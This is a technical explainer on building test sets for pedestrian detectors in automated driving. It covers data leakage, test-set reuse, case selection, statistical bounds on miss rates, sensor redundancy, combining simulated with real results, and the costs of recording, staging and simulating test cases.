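Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue in *Fail2Drive* that tests in the CARLA simulator typically reuse scenarios from training, so a program may succeed by remembering them. They built 200 test routes with 17 new classes of scenario. The routes form 100 pairs with the same road, starting points and traffic, but only one route in each pair contains the new element (*BLUE*, 2026). On average, the tested programs' success rate was 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar scenarios, according to Futurism.

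Some of the new scenarios may also be harder. Gerstenecker and colleagues provide a program that uses privileged information to check that a scenario can be solved, but this check doesn't show that both routes in a pair are equally hard.

A simulated test case also isn't independent of the training data if it reuses 3D models from training. If a detector has trained on a simulated woman in a grey coat, a test that puts her on a new street still shows it a pedestrian it has seen before. The team can reserve some person models, vehicles and streets for testing and list them by name, which makes overlap easier to check than in real recordings. Edited photographs need the same care, because adding rain to a training image doesn't make it independent.

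### Testing a split for leakage

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2025) propose *D-LeDe*, a method that checks whether test images have leaked into the training data by leaking some on purpose. They copy 10% of the test images into the training data, replacing the same number of training images, and retrain the detector, then repeat this with 20%. The detector's score should jump if the split was clean, so if each step raises it by 5% or less, the split probably contained leaked images already.

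The rule comes from Cirrus, a dataset of 6,285 images in seven separate sequences. Mean average precision rose 22.4% after the first 10%, from 0.486 to 0.595. On a split of KITTI it rose only 0.47%, from 0.852 to 0.856, which the method treated as a sign of leakage in that split. Comparing image hashes supported this result, finding more than 27,000 similar pairs of training and test images in KITTI and 47 in Cirrus.

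However, an easy but clean dataset could also produce a small jump and look contaminated, because a detector that already does well has little room to improve. Even with every test image in the training data, the KITTI score reached only 0.921, or 8% above the starting point. The 5% rule is also based on one dataset and one type of detector, and each step requires retraining. Hashing takes less computation and identifies which images to remove, so it is the better first check.

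### What practitioners report

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten practitioners from two teams at one carmaker. Two designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified the results. All six who worked on data or models had encountered leakage, in university projects or at work. Those who had encountered it at work said they found it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production.

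Most blamed the way they had split the data. One had pooled images from all the vehicles and split them at random. Another mentioned repeatedly re-splitting the data, which leaves no images the model has never trained on. A third found drives through the same place in opposite directions. An image hash would probably miss these because the pictures look different, but a map of GPS positions would show them.

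The usual warning sign was a score that seemed implausibly high. One engineer became suspicious because a model did unexpectedly well in situations where it had little training data. Others compared images by their embeddings or grouped them by place. They recommended checking every new batch for similar images and keeping a fixed evaluation set from entirely different locations.

One system designer didn't consider leakage at work and saw it as a problem for model developers. If designers with this view also write the data requirements, they may ask for rain and darkness but forget to ask for separate streets for training and testing. The study covers only one company, and interviews can't reveal leaks that nobody noticed, so it is better evidence of what causes leakage than of how often leakage reaches production.

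### Why test sets wear out

Willers and colleagues warn that even a perfectly separated test set loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between models. They don't measure the effect, but a simple calculation shows its rough size. Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests them on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the best variant will show a miss rate of about 8.2% on average. The team will report that figure, but the detector will still miss about 10% of pedestrians in new data. Real variants tend to miss many of the same pedestrians, which makes the effect smaller, but comparing hundreds of variants would make it larger.

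Hawkins and colleagues distinguish an internal test set, which developers may use, from verification data, which they may not see. Their main reason is that developers can always find a model that handles one particular sample. If they see that the detector missed a woman in a white coat, they can add her picture to the training data, and the next version will find her but may still miss other people in white coats. Hiding the sample forces developers to deal with the whole class of failure.

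The separation should be stricter for more critical components, up to separate teams or organisations. Hawkins and colleagues also call for a log of the measures taken to keep the data from the developers.

Hiding the test data makes it harder to repair the detector, because developers need to know what went wrong. The verification team can describe the condition ("people in white coats, beyond 40 metres") and let the developers collect their own examples, though each description still reveals something about the test set. Once developers have seen a test case, the team can move it to the development data, replace it with a new one from the same condition, and record how often it has used the remaining test cases.

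### What a new case adds

The simplest reason to add a test case is that it supplies a missing combination of conditions. Sahu and Carlan looked for such gaps in 1,000 test images for a network that marks railway tracks. The images contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, but none showed fog. When they added artificial fog to all the images, the network's mean intersection over union fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

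A known triggering condition is a stronger reason to add a test case, especially if the team also adds a matching case without that condition. For example, if the condition is a low sun, the second case could show the same woman at the same kerb with the sun high.

A test case that is far from existing ones can reveal conditions that nobody listed. Surprise adequacy measures this distance using the network's internal activations. Song and colleagues report the underlying assumption that a good test input should be surprising, but not excessively so. An image of random noise, for example, would be very surprising but useless. A team at Axis tried surprise adequacy for choosing new data but settled on a different measure, partly because the calculation didn't scale to its datasets of 100,000 to 10 million images. There is no general threshold for how surprising a case should be, and a high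 score may reflect only a new camera.

Expected harm is another reason to add a test case. If the team ranks candidates with a score such as Hüger's RISC, it should record the score's weights with each case.

Finally, engineers may suspect a particular defect. Sahu and Carlan borrow this idea from software testing, where a good test case is one that can reveal a fault at reasonable cost. Their procedure has four steps:

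1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it addresses.
2. Apply it to the test set, and collect new cases if the result is below the target.
3. Run the model on the new cases and keep those that lower its score.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other defects.

The procedure was tested on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test set, 32.6% after artificial snow was added, and 98.3% when images were altered to produce unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. The procedure can therefore find inputs on which the network fails. But these inputs were altered versions of existing images, so the results don't show that real snow is equally harmful, or that a camera would ever produce the images with the 98.3% miss rate.

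### Cases that only the current model fails

Keeping the cases that lower the current model's score makes the test set depend on that model. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate cases, and the old and new detectors each fail 100 of them, with 30 in common. If the team keeps only the old detector's failures, the old detector passes none of the 100 cases and the new one passes 70. The new detector looks far better, though both fail 100 of the 1,000 candidates, because the test set leaves out the 70 cases that only the new detector fails.

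Some failures also happen by chance. If a detector fails a borderline scene in one attempt out of five, a team that keeps failed scenes as test cases will collect many such scenes, and the detector will pass most of them on the next run even if the software has not changed.

A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate a condition, but a poor basis for choosing individual test cases. If the detector misses an object in snow, the team can work out the cause, collect new scenes where that cause is present, and keep them whether or not the detector passes them. A later model is then tested on the condition rather than only on scenes that an earlier model failed.

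### A record of origin and selection

Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to record in a data generation log how it collected, processed and added to the data. For simulated data, the team should include the simulator's configuration so that somebody else can generate the same scene. For reused data, it should explain why the data suit the new system.

The record for each case should include its source, date, place, sensor version and labelling rules, along with the requirement it tests and the reason it was chosen. It should also list the models that have already run on it, because a case becomes less informative with repeated use. Without the reason for selection, nobody can tell later whether the scene came from ordinary traffic or from a search for failures, so the case cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

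### When the criteria conflict

The more unusual a scene is, the harder it is to show that it could happen. Futurism describes a Fail2Drive scene in which an elephant crosses a city street. The scene is irrelevant to a requirement to detect pedestrians, but it is a reasonable test of a requirement to stop for any large obstacle, because a car should stop even for a kind of obstacle it hasn't encountered before. But a failure in this scene should carry almost no weight in an estimate of the accident rate. Another scene in the same collection, a fire engine parked in the road, clearly could happen and is much more likely.

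Keeping test data independent of training data can conflict with matching the system's real use. A driverless train on a branch line will pass the same stations every day, and its developers may legitimately train on recordings of them. The test should measure performance on that line, so the team should keep the places the same but use different dates, people, vehicles and weather. A car sold throughout Britain will drive on streets that its developers never recorded, so its test data need to come from places that are not in the training data.

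Independence can also conflict with a close sensor match. The recordings that best match the deployed camera usually come from the development fleet, which drives the same few routes. Independence is even harder to maintain when data are scarce. One engineer in the interview study had deliberately included test data in the training set of a pilot because there was too little training and test data. The team rightly never released that model, since nobody could have trusted its score.

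### One rainy night scene in three versions

In this invented example, the makers of the crossing detector want to extend its ODD, which excludes night, to lit streets at night with up to 3 millimetres of rain an hour. Their test set has no clip of a pedestrian in dark clothing, half hidden by a van, under these conditions. They need a one-second clip of 30 frames that shows a woman in this situation 50 metres away, and they have three candidates.

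| Criterion | Newly recorded | Filtered from the company's archive | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Passes: detection at 50 m | Passes: lidar confirms 50 m | Passes: distance set to 50 m |
| ODD | Passes: gauge shows 2 mm/h | Unclear: tag says only "rain" | Fails: rain falls on a dry road |
| Sensor | Passes: current camera | Unclear: older camera, 20 cm lower | Unclear: no matched recording at night |
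| Ground truth | Passes: measured position, two annotators | Fails: labels on two of 30 frames | Passes: exact position, visible part checked |
| Independence | Fails: training drive 3 m away | Passes: district absent from training | Fails: training used the same person model |
| Information | Passes: missing combination | Passes: missing combination | Passes: missing combination |
| Record | Passes: complete log | Unclear: no record of the search | Passes: settings and software version saved |

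None of the candidates is ready. The recorded one needs a new location, and the team has to wait for another rainy night. The team could easily have avoided this by comparing the planned location with a map of the training drives.

For the filtered clip, weather records can supply the amount of rain, and annotators can label the other 28 frames. The change of camera is harder to address. The team could mount the old and new cameras on one car, record similar scenes and compare the detector's results. If the results often differ, the team has to exclude the clip. The team also needs to find out who searched the archive and how. If the detector under test supplied the tags, the search could return only pedestrians that the detector had already found.

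The simulated version needs a wet road that reflects the street lamps, and a person model reserved for testing. Until a matched recording shows that the simulated reflections affect the detector as real ones do, the team can use the scene to look for weaknesses but not to show that the detector meets its requirement. The new recording can be used for this comparison if the team rebuilds the place where it was made in the simulator.

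Once one version is in the test set, the others no longer fill a missing combination, so they need another reason to be included. Showing a different street and a different woman would be a good reason, because a single clip is weak evidence about a whole condition. A hundred simulated copies that differ only in the position of the raindrops would add very little.

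## What test results say about the failure rate in operation

If every case in a test set has met the admission criteria and the crossing detector misses nobody, its true miss rate may be zero or just too low for a test of that size to reveal. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least the rates of misses and false alarms as evidence that perception works acceptably. But Hoss and colleagues note that the standard doesn't prescribe how to do the tests.

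### The size of a test without failures

Let *p* be the share of pedestrians that the detector misses. If the cases are independent, the detector gets through *n* of them without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the team needs so many cases that a detector with a miss rate of *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

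For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, *n* is 29,956 cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive the same rule. Raising the confidence to 99.99% roughly triples the number of cases.

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing such a test by missing at least one in 30,000 cases. The team can reduce this risk by planning a larger test that allows a miss or two, since 47,400 cases with at most one miss, or 63,000 with at most two, support the same claim. But before testing, it has to choose the number of cases and how many misses to allow. If it starts with 30,000 cases and extends the test to 47,400 after one miss, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing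 instead of the intended 5%.

### The road miles needed to prove a low death rate

The same formula underlies a well-known estimate of how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well, meaning at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock write in *Driving to Safety* that the test fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances.

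Waymo has almost certainly now passed 275 million miles without a human driver. It reported 271.3 million up to June 2026, having added 50 million in the previous three months. Even so, it doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The software also changed over the several years it took to drive these miles, and a manufacturer can't collect such miles before its first car is on the road.

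Gottschalk and colleagues made a similar estimate for camera images in Germany. In their most favourable case, they assume that human drivers cause one death per 250 million kilometres, that automated cars must be ten times safer, and that perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. With one labelled image for every ten metres driven, a test would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues admit that several of these factors are guesses. Software now does much of the labelling, but even at a thousandth of the price, the labels would cost more than a billion euros.

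### Frames are not independent cases

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 in 17 minutes, but these are not independent test cases. If the detector misses a woman in a grey coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. The correlation between two frames measures how closely their results are related. It is 0 if a miss in one does not change the probability of a miss in the other, and 1 if both always have the same result.

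If every pair of frames in a clip has the same correlation, then

equivalent independent cases = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per clip − 1) × correlation)

With clips of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 10,000 frames from 100 clips then carry as much information about the miss rate as 198 independent cases. If the detector misses nobody in these frames, the team can claim a miss rate below about 1.5%, not the 0.03% they would get by treating every frame as independent.

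The formula also suggests how to spend the labelling effort. The table again assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Clips | Labelled frames per clip | Labels | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |

Labelling ten times as many frames in the same clips adds almost nothing, whereas spreading the 10,000 labels over ten times as many clips gives nine times the information. (A team still needs some fully labelled clips to check a rule such as "no more than one miss in five frames".)

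The correlation between frames is hard to know. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after the car has driven ten metres. At 60 km/h, a clip of 100 frames covers about 56 metres, so under that assumption it would count as five or six independent cases, compared with two at a correlation of 0.5. Ten metres is probably too short for a pedestrian detector, because a pedestrian wears the same coat throughout the car's approach. The team can estimate the correlation from the detector's misses, but not if the test produces none.

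Counting each clip as one case is safer. A hundred clips without a failure then support a claim that the detector fails in fewer than 3% of clips. Even this claim is too strong if many clips show the same street or the same person. Lambertenghi and colleagues leave the effect of such dependencies on statistical guarantees to future research. These corrections do not fix data leakage, which makes the measured miss rate too low.

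### Correcting for too many hard cases

Suppose night rain makes up 2% of the detector's encounters with pedestrians, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in night rain and 1% of all others. Its miss rate in operation is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%

A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would give 5.5%. To correct this, the team weights each case by its condition's share of real encounters divided by that condition's share of the test set.

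| | Share of encounters | Test cases | Misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 2% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Everything else | 98% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.96 | 19.6 |
| Total | 100% | 2,000 | 110 | | 23.6 |

Dividing 23.6 by 2,000 gives the correct 1.18%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. They draw more of the cases that matter, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

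Reweighting removes the bias, but the result can be less precise. The overall estimate from these 2,000 cases has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 2,000 cases in their natural proportions. The enriched set measures the miss rate in night rain much more precisely, with a margin of about 2 points, compared with about 9 for the natural set, which would contain only 40 such cases. A team that cared only about the overall rate would make night rain about 6% of the set, three times its natural share, rather than half.

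Weighting gives the right failure rate only if the cases within each condition are typical of that condition. If the team chose its night-rain clips because an earlier detector failed on them, the 10% failure rate is probably too high, and changing the weight for night rain as a whole can't correct it. The team also can't correct for unnoticed differences between its clips and real traffic.

### Unknown exposure and missing conditions

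A team that doesn't know how common night rain is can calculate the result for several plausible values. If night rain makes up between 1% and 5% of encounters, the operational miss rate is between 1.09% and 1.45%. With no information about exposure, the team could say only that the rate lies between 1% and 10%. If the narrower range is still too wide for a decision, the team has to measure exposure, which often takes less work than testing because counting rainy nights requires no labelled pedestrians.

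If the test set contains no night rain, reweighting can't help, because there is no result to weight. The detector might find everyone in night rain or nobody, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere between 0.98% and 2.98%. This uncertainty matters even more when the target is stricter. If the target is a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, misses in an untested condition that makes up 2% of encounters could alone make the overall rate 200 times the target. The team can collect the missing cases, or exclude night rain from the operational design domain and show that the car recognises it and doesn't drive itself in it. The team can also argue from similar conditions, such as dry nights and rainy days, but night and rain together may be harder than either alone.

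### BMW's vote among three sensors

Engineers can reduce the test data they need by building the system from several sensors and testing each one. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, each with its own detection software. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so a miss or false alarm by only one sensor doesn't change whether the car brakes.

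In the example, the team collects 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. It would be rash to conclude that the first sensor never fails. Werling and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian estimate, which begins by treating every failure probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates this with the data:

estimated failure probability = (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

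This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

The last term is there because the first three count an encounter in which all three sensors fail three times. To reach the same estimate by testing the finished car as a whole, the team would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, about a hundred times as many. (For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.1 in 100,000, the earlier formula requires about 270,000. The Bayesian figure is a best estimate and carries no such guarantee.)

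The saving matters because testing the whole system on the partly blocked motorway lane in BMW's main example would take two million successful runs. At ten minutes a run, that is 38 years of driving day and night.

### When sensors miss the same pedestrian

This calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a "first analysis", and recognise that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object.

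Gottschalk and colleagues work out how much a small dependence matters. If two sensors each fail with a small probability *p*, then

probability that both fail ≈ *p*² + correlation × *p*

When *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.01, the second term is ten times the first. For very reliable systems, a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in test data to a factor of about 100, compared with tens of thousands under independence.

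The measured correlations were far higher. Two networks that recognise handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 between their errors when they shared training data, and 0.58 when they didn't. Using a different network design made hardly any difference. These small networks processed the same image, so the figures probably overstate the correlation between the errors of a camera and a radar. In another experiment, the networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving.

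In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on real sensor data from nuScenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The fourth column below is the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
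|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

These figures correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.16. The miss rates look high partly because the test counts a badly placed box as a miss, and because the data include distant and mostly hidden objects. Shared misses occur because the same conditions impair both sensors. A van can hide a pedestrian from both, and a distant pedestrian fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. When a pedestrian was far away and had few laser points, both detectors missed them 82% of the time.

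If the two weaker sensors in BMW's example had a correlation of 0.16, the vote would fail about 40 times in 100,000 encounters instead of 1.1 times. The 1,000 encounters probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is about a two-in-three chance that they include no pedestrian that both of those sensors miss. Gottschalk and colleagues show that directly proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system, which is the effort the vote was meant to save.

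Splitting the data by shared causes recovers part of the saving. Suppose two sensors each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 10% in dense fog, and fog makes up 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses 0.2% overall, and multiplying these rates implies that both miss the same pedestrian in 4 of every million encounters. Calculating separately for fog and ordinary conditions gives 101 in a million, even though the sensors are independent within each condition. BMW's framework estimates performance separately for each scenario, such as one with only stationary objects, and trains its three channels on separate data. These measures make the independence assumption more plausible, but they can't account for a shared cause that nobody has identified.

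Some shared causes of failure lie outside the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Even fully independent detection software wouldn't protect the car from these faults. BMW's calculation is a good argument for building a car with three kinds of sensor, but the figure of 1.1 in 100,000 needs separate evidence that the sensors rarely fail together.

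### Combining simulated and real results

A few real tests can show how far to trust many simulated ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a method from the chip maker NVIDIA that uses two groups of scenes. The team runs the first group both in reality and in simulation, and a much larger second group only in simulation. It then calculates

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average in the second group − simulated average in the first group)

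Suppose the detector misses 6 pedestrians in 200 real encounters (3%) and 8 in the simulated copies (4%), with 4 pedestrians missed in both. In 10,000 further simulated encounters it misses 6%. The 200 encounters were apparently easier than usual, so the real figure of 3% is probably too low. The factor β determines how much of the difference to add. It depends on how closely the paired results agree, and here it comes to about 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 4%. (These numbers are invented.)

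A poor simulator doesn't bias this estimate, because the simulated averages appear only as a difference between two groups of scenes. If the simulator is always too easy, the error cancels out. If its results have nothing to do with reality, β is close to zero and the team is left with its real tests. The gain depends on the correlation between real and simulated results:

remaining variance ≈ 1 − correlation² × (share of scenes that are only simulated)

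Luo and colleagues combined real and simulated results to estimate how close a car came to another vehicle at intersections. They used recorded drives rebuilt in a simulator, with 138 scenes that had both real and simulated results and 781 that had only simulated results. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have required 807 scenes for the same precision. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only 6%, partly because the training used 50 of the 200 pairs.

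The driving results concern distances, which vary in every scene. Miss rates are harder to estimate this way because most scenes have the same result. If the detector misses nobody in the real half of the pairs, there is no variation to correlate, so β is zero and the simulations do not improve the estimate. The method is therefore useful for miss rates of a few per cent but not for proving a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a few hundred real encounters. It also assumes that all scenes are random samples from real operation. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenes, and a good average can hide poor performance in the worst ones.

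Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a narrower range for the average isn't a general measure of confidence in the simulator. They suggest leaving the verdict on a test unresolved if a plausible error in the simulator could change it.

### Choosing which clips to label

A team with 100,000 unlabelled clips and the money to label 1,000 faces a similar problem. It can let a large model label every clip, compare the detector's output with these automatic labels, and correct the result using the 1,000 human-labelled clips. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Luo and colleagues mention that others have used it to reduce human labelling when evaluating language models. The formula is the same as for simulation, with the automatic labels in place of the simulator.

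The team can also choose the clips more cleverly than at random. Suppose the detector and the large model disagree on 2,000 clips and agree on the other 98,000. People label 500 clips drawn at random from each group and find these (invented) results:

| Group | Share of clips | Labelled | Clips with a real miss | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 2% | 500 | 200 (40%) | 0.80% |
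| Models agree | 98% | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 0.20% |

The detector fails in about 1% of clips. A purely random selection would have needed about 2,450 labels for the same precision.

To measure the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, the team should use only about 180 of its 1,000 labels on clips where the models disagree and the rest on clips where they agree. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the agreements, where the single miss found represents about 196 clips in the full collection. Labeling only the disagreements, where almost all the misses turn up, would give the team plenty of material for improving the detector, but it would put the failure rate at 0.8% and overlook every pedestrian that both models miss.

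Whatever the rule, every clip needs a known chance of selection greater than zero, or the team can't work out the weights afterwards.

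## Dividing a test budget among the three routes

Once a team knows how many cases of each condition it needs, it can compare sources by the cost per admitted test case, meaning one that has passed the admission checks. This is fairer than comparing the price of an hour's driving with the price of a rendered image, because most hours of driving yield no usable case.

For recording on the road:

cost per case = cost per hour ÷ (occurrences per hour × share of cases admitted) + labelling

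For filtering an archive, until it runs out of cases:

cost per case = cost of reviewing a search result ÷ share of results that are correct + labelling

For simulation:

cost per case = (building + validation) ÷ number of cases + rendering

A correct search result may still be unusable, for instance because it came from a different camera, so the team should count only usable results. Staging is a kind of recording, but its costs resemble those of simulation because the team pays once to plan the scene and prepare the track, and then pays for each run.

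### A condition seen once in 200 hours

Suppose the team needs 300 cases of a wheelchair user half hidden by a parked van, and its test cars encounter one every 200 hours of driving. (All numbers here are illustrative.) Recording 300 cases on the road takes about 60,000 hours, or 30 years for one car that drives 2,000 hours a year. If a quarter of the cases fail the admission checks, the total rises to 80,000 hours. An archive of 10,000 hours holds only about 50 cases, so even a perfect search can't find more.

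The next table assumes that every case passes the checks.

| Route | Assumed prices | Cost per case | Cost of 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on the road | €100 an hour, €50 for labelling | €20,050 | €6,015,000 |
| Filtering the archive | €1 per result, 4% of results correct, €50 for labelling | €75 | Only about 50 available, for €3,750 |
| Staging | €20,000 for preparation, €100 per run, €50 for labelling | €217 | €65,000 |
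| Simulation | €100,000 for building, €50,000 for validation, €5 for rendering | €505 | €151,500 |

The cheapest plan is to take 50 cases from the archive and stage the other 250, for €61,250. This saves only €3,750 compared with staging all 300, but the archive clips show real wheelchair users on real streets. Three hundred staged runs with two volunteers and one van provide far less evidence than 300 independent cases. Paying 30 volunteers €500 each to bring their own wheelchairs would add €50 per case across all 300, which is probably worth the cost.

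### When staging or a simulator becomes cheaper

At these prices, staging costs less than road recording from the second case onwards. Recording 300 cases on the road would be cheaper than staging them only if the condition came up more than once every 100 minutes.

Road recording costs less per case when one drive covers several conditions. If the same 60,000 hours supplied 300 cases of each of 20 equally rare conditions, each case would cost €1,050. That is still almost five times the cost of staging a case, but some conditions are impossible to stage.

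The simulator's position depends heavily on the cost of validating it:

| Validation cost | Cheaper than road recording from | Cheaper than staging from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cases | 552 cases |
| €50,000 | 8 cases | 897 cases |
| €150,000 | 13 cases | 1,587 cases |

Each additional €14,500 spent on validating the simulator for a condition raises the number of cases at which it becomes cheaper than staging by 100. Using the simulator for more conditions lowers this threshold per condition, because the team builds it only once, though it must validate it for each condition. With ten conditions of 300 cases each, a simulated case costs €205, slightly less than the €217 for a staged one, and validation makes up four fifths of the simulator's cost.

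A team can't save this money by skipping validation. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), test results have value in a safety case only if the team has validated the tools used to produce them. The paper lists simulators, sensor models, scenario databases, and test-track targets and measuring equipment among these tools. The example includes validation costs only for the simulator, so it somewhat understates the cost of the other routes.

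Validating a simulator can also yield test cases. The €50,000 in the example would pay for preparing the track and staging 200 runs to compare with the simulator. The team can admit these runs as real test cases, so it would need only 100 more. Staging those would cost another €15,000, while building the simulator costs €100,000. If a team can stage a condition, a simulator makes sense only when the team needs many more cases than the validation runs provide.

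Luo and colleagues give a formula for dividing a fixed budget between real and simulated scenes when the team combines the results into one estimate. It assumes that the team also simulates every real scene. Rearranged, it is

simulated scenes per real scene = correlation ÷ √(1 − correlation²) × √(cost of a real scene ÷ cost of a simulated scene)

With €45,000 to spend on runs, the team could stage 300 cases at €150 each. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, it can get a more precise estimate by staging 218 cases, simulating those same cases, and simulating about 2,250 other scenes. That estimate is as precise as one from about 830 real cases. At a correlation of 0.5, the best division gives only the precision of 327 real cases, and below about 0.35 the team should spend the whole budget on real cases.

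The formula leaves out the €100,000 cost of building the simulator. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the gain equals about 530 staged runs, or €80,000, which is less than that cost. The method is worthwhile when the team already has a simulator or can use one for several conditions.

### The usual order of work

A team normally specifies the conditions first, then searches its archive, records or stages what is missing, and simulates what it can't record. The archive search comes early because it is cheap and shows how rare a condition is. If a thorough search finds 50 cases in 10,000 hours of recordings, the team would have to drive about 200 hours to record each new one.

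Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, follow a similar order in planning a dataset for trucks and trams in Darmstadt. They define the scenarios, check what existing datasets contain, list the gaps, plan recordings to fill them, and repeat until the coverage is adequate. They checked the existing datasets by looking up the recorded positions in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained public map. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck. There are 33 roundabouts that trucks can use and 49 tram crossings within ten kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt.

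These counts measure which places a dataset contains, not how well a detector works there. They still help with planning, because a driver could visit all 33 roundabouts in a few days. Kroth and colleagues rate the road network as very easy to plan for and the weather as moderately easy. Roadworks and other road users are hard to plan for because no map shows where they will be. This suggests recording permanent features on the road and staging encounters with people.

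The older *Mcity Data Collection for Automated Vehicles Study* (2019) combines the two. Drivers recorded more than 50 hours on open roads, and the team staged 18 scenarios at Mcity, a test facility, in 255 runs that included road users breaking traffic rules.

Simulation is most useful for scenes that are too dangerous to stage or have too many variants, but the team should keep some real cases to check it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes 10,782 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a real vehicle. The real experiments helped calibrate the simulation and confirmed that perception got worse as expected. If the same runs are used for both, their agreement with the simulation is weaker evidence, so a team should keep some runs out of the calibration.

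Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat* and found no universally fixed order of tests. Test plans depended on the function, the ODD, the available data and the system's maturity, and teams returned to earlier kinds of test as the software changed. Engineers moved tests into simulation because physical tests are expensive and can be dangerous, but kept physical tests for questions about hardware, delays and sensor effects. One interviewee described how much work it takes to equip a vehicle with cameras and recording devices before testing can start. An hourly driving cost should include a share of the cost of this work.

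Simulation may have to come first for construction machinery, which has few public datasets. Schuster and colleagues explain that test drives are very expensive and affordable only late in development, when prototypes are mature. They acknowledge that simulation takes extra effort at the start, though faster development might make up for it later.

### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Test results can also guide later spending. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with a testing stage and a training stage.

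In the first stage, engineers use the safety requirements to decide which features of the ODD to test, such as the time of day, the weather and the distance to a pedestrian. They generate synthetic test images for combinations of these features, using larger combinations only where they are critical for safety. The detector performs acceptably in a condition if

probability that its score reaches the target in that condition ≥ 1 − α

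where α is a small number that the team chooses. If the detector doesn't meet this rule, there are two possible reasons. In a data gap, there are too few results for a reliable estimate. In a confirmed performance gap, there are enough results to show that the detector is too weak.

Suppose a detector may miss at most 5% of wheelchair users. If it misses one out of ten in testing, its true miss rate could be below 1% or above 40%, so the team should buy more test cases. If it misses 60 out of 500, its miss rate is clearly above the limit, and the team should spend the money on improving the detector instead.

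In the second stage, engineers generate synthetic images of the weak condition, add them to the real training data, retrain the detector and test it again. They may also revise the requirements based on what they learn.

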